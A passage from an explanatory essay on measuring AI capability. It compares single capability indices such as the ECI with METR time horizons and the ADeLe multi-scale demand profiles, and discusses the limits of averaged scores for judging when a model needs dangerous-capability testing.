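The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the one they were predicting, but removing benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference. The method therefore needs at least one other test that ranks models in a similar way, which test D in the worked example at the start lacked. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that they can't reliably predict scores for a model whose strengths and weaknesses resemble no other model's, and they haven't tested their method on audio or robotics. Nobody has shown that scores on text benchmarks could have predicted how badly general models would do at finding the beat in a recording.

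### Predicting the length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. METR's results were not among the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so they provided an outside test of its capability scores.

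The researchers took about 60% of the models with known time horizons and fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the remaining models:

| Predictor | Variance in log time horizon predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Overall capability score | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath alone (about ten models) | 0.97 |
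| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

FrontierMath's high figure could easily be due to chance with so few models. SWE-bench Verified, which also tests software skills, predicted worse than guessing the average. Combining many benchmarks therefore seems to predict better than using one, partly because the errors of individual tests tend to cancel out.

This test is easier than it looks, because both capability scores and time horizons rose steadily over the period. A model's release date alone would probably predict its time horizon quite well. Predicting differences between models released around the same time is harder. The ten most capable models in the study scored within about 0.2 units of one another, a difference that corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon on the fitted line.

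The test also can't be repeated in its original form. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks now used to calculate the ECI, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

Most generations of Claude have done better on software than the formula predicts, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Claude's weakness in maths may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general ECI in that subject. Someone choosing a model for programming could improve the forecast by considering who developed the model, but would need to keep checking that the pattern still held.

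### Matching a model to what a task requires

Another approach is to rate what each task requires and how much of each requirement a model can meet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed one such system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven describe cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two describe how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with written criteria and examples for every level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

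A language model applied these criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To profile an AI model, researchers give it the questions and record how its success rate changes as each demand increases. They can then rate the demands of a new question and compare them with the model's profile.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four scales. A model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2. Comparing the averages would give the opposite prediction, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

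To make more accurate forecasts, the researchers train a small program, called an assessor, on the question ratings and the model's past successes and failures. They measure its accuracy with the AUROC. If we pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1.

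Across 15 models, the AUROC averaged 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks the assessor had never seen. The ADeLe Team reports a range of 0.73 to 0.85 for individual models on the unfamiliar tasks. The small drop is encouraging because forecasts based on surface features of the text often fail on new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues found that their assessor outperformed such forecasts, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

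An overall score on its own would have an AUROC of 0.5 for any one model, because it gives every question the same chance of success. That is too easy to beat, so a fairer comparison would combine the overall score with one difficulty rating for each question. The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension still predicts much less well than many, but the AUROC figures above don't show how much of the accuracy comes from using 18 scales instead of one.

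ADeLe can also detect only the gaps that its scales cover. Zhou and colleagues left out auditory processing because they were studying language models, so this version could not show whether a model can follow a beat. Its results come from models that are now old, and the most advanced of them was OpenAI's o1.

### The case against factor analysis

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI models because it needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability cannot appear as a factor, just as tests given only to chimpanzees can't reveal an ability they all lack. A later generation may produce different factors even if the tests stay the same. ADeLe avoids this problem by fixing the scales in advance, so a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models researchers have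 tested.

This is a good reason not to treat factors as a list of what AI models can do. But a dominant general factor is compatible with large gaps on particular tests, as with test D, so the ADeLe Team goes too far when it also says that models can't have both uneven skills and only one to three underlying abilities.

The choice of tests is also a problem for single scores. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities needed to answer their questions. On the team's measure of validity, the best benchmark scored 40% and nine scored 0%. These figures depend on the team's criteria, but they suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it adds to an average score.

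### What the average of a profile hides

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different profile in 2025, defining artificial general intelligence by ten abilities. These abilities, which include hearing, come from a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy. Each counts for 10% of a total score.

The profile of ten scores contains much more information than the total. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth would score 90% overall, and so would a system with 90% on all ten. The first could be useless for any job that needs the missing ability. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would give the first system 0% and the second 90%. But 0% would be too low for a job that doesn't need the missing ability. No way of averaging suits every task, because tasks need different combinations of abilities.

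The ADeLe Team objects that profiles like this one can't predict performance well because they lack scales for rating the demands of individual tasks. The profiles still have some use, since a score of zero for hearing is a clear warning about any task that involves sound.

### Scores without natural units

Suppose one model improves from 130 to 140 on the ECI and another from 150 to 160. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nothing in the data shows that these improvements are equal. We can usually tell which of two models is more capable, but not by how much.

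The logistic function in the ECI's formula determines the size of each step on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of progress, and so does going from 73% to 88%. With a straight line instead, the second gain would be about two-thirds as large as the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and found that it predicted scores about as well as the logistic function, so predictive accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either one.

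Time horizons make the problem more obvious. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. But when Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that doubling the time horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points. By that estimate, the update was worth six or seven points, about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

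Epoch AI says that equal steps on the ECI should in theory be equally "impressive", though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis replies that this is true only because of how Epoch built the scale.

A better defence is that forecasts don't require natural units. If researchers stretched part of the capability scale and adjusted their formula to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same. One reply to Lewis's post points out that even temperature scales depend on the choice of measurement, and that engineers manage with models that link what they can measure to the outcomes they need. In AI, this means judging a score by how well it predicts a specific outcome, such as whether a model will complete a certain kind of task.

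This defence works for forecasts and rankings, but not for claims about whether progress is speeding up. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis suggests that some of this increase may come from the many new reasoning benchmarks introduced around the same time, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests do. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, but the evidence for a real acceleration is also weak, because the paper's method falsely detected one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

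### Trends, rankings and danger thresholds

A single score is good for showing that models as a whole are improving. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" repeatedly left out random sets of benchmarks, and the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A single score is also good enough to rank models roughly, though small differences between scores mean little.

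It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model has become dangerous in one area. Suppose a developer gives two models scores in four areas, on a scale like the ECI's, and averages them:

| | Maths | Software | Science | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 155 | 150 | 165 | 155 |
| Model B | 160 | 155 | 160 | 145 | 155 |

The developer will add safeguards if a model can complete at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. These tasks have a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1 per point. From the models' average scores, the ECI formula predicts 50% for both, so neither appears to need safeguards. From their cybersecurity scores, it predicts 73% for Model A and 27% for Model B, so only Model A appears to need them.

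Even without such uneven skills, a forecast of 50% would not be very reassuring. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, there is about a one-in-six chance that the true figure is above 60%. That risk might be acceptable to someone choosing a chatbot, but not to someone deciding whether to release a model that could help attackers.

The real ECI would be an especially poor guide to performance on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to create a separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI score but no general ECI score.

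Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on the model's capabilities and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of a method for calculating a general capability score, Anthropic used a score of this kind to track progress over time and assessed biological and cyber risks with separate tests. The ADeLe Team adds that the card discusses how such scores are limited because they depend on the other models and benchmarks in the data.

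A general score can still help developers decide when to run these tests. If a new model scores well above its predecessors, its dangerous skills may have improved too, and developers should test them before release. But an unchanged overall score doesn't justify skipping the tests, because extra training in one area could improve a dangerous skill while hardly affecting the average.
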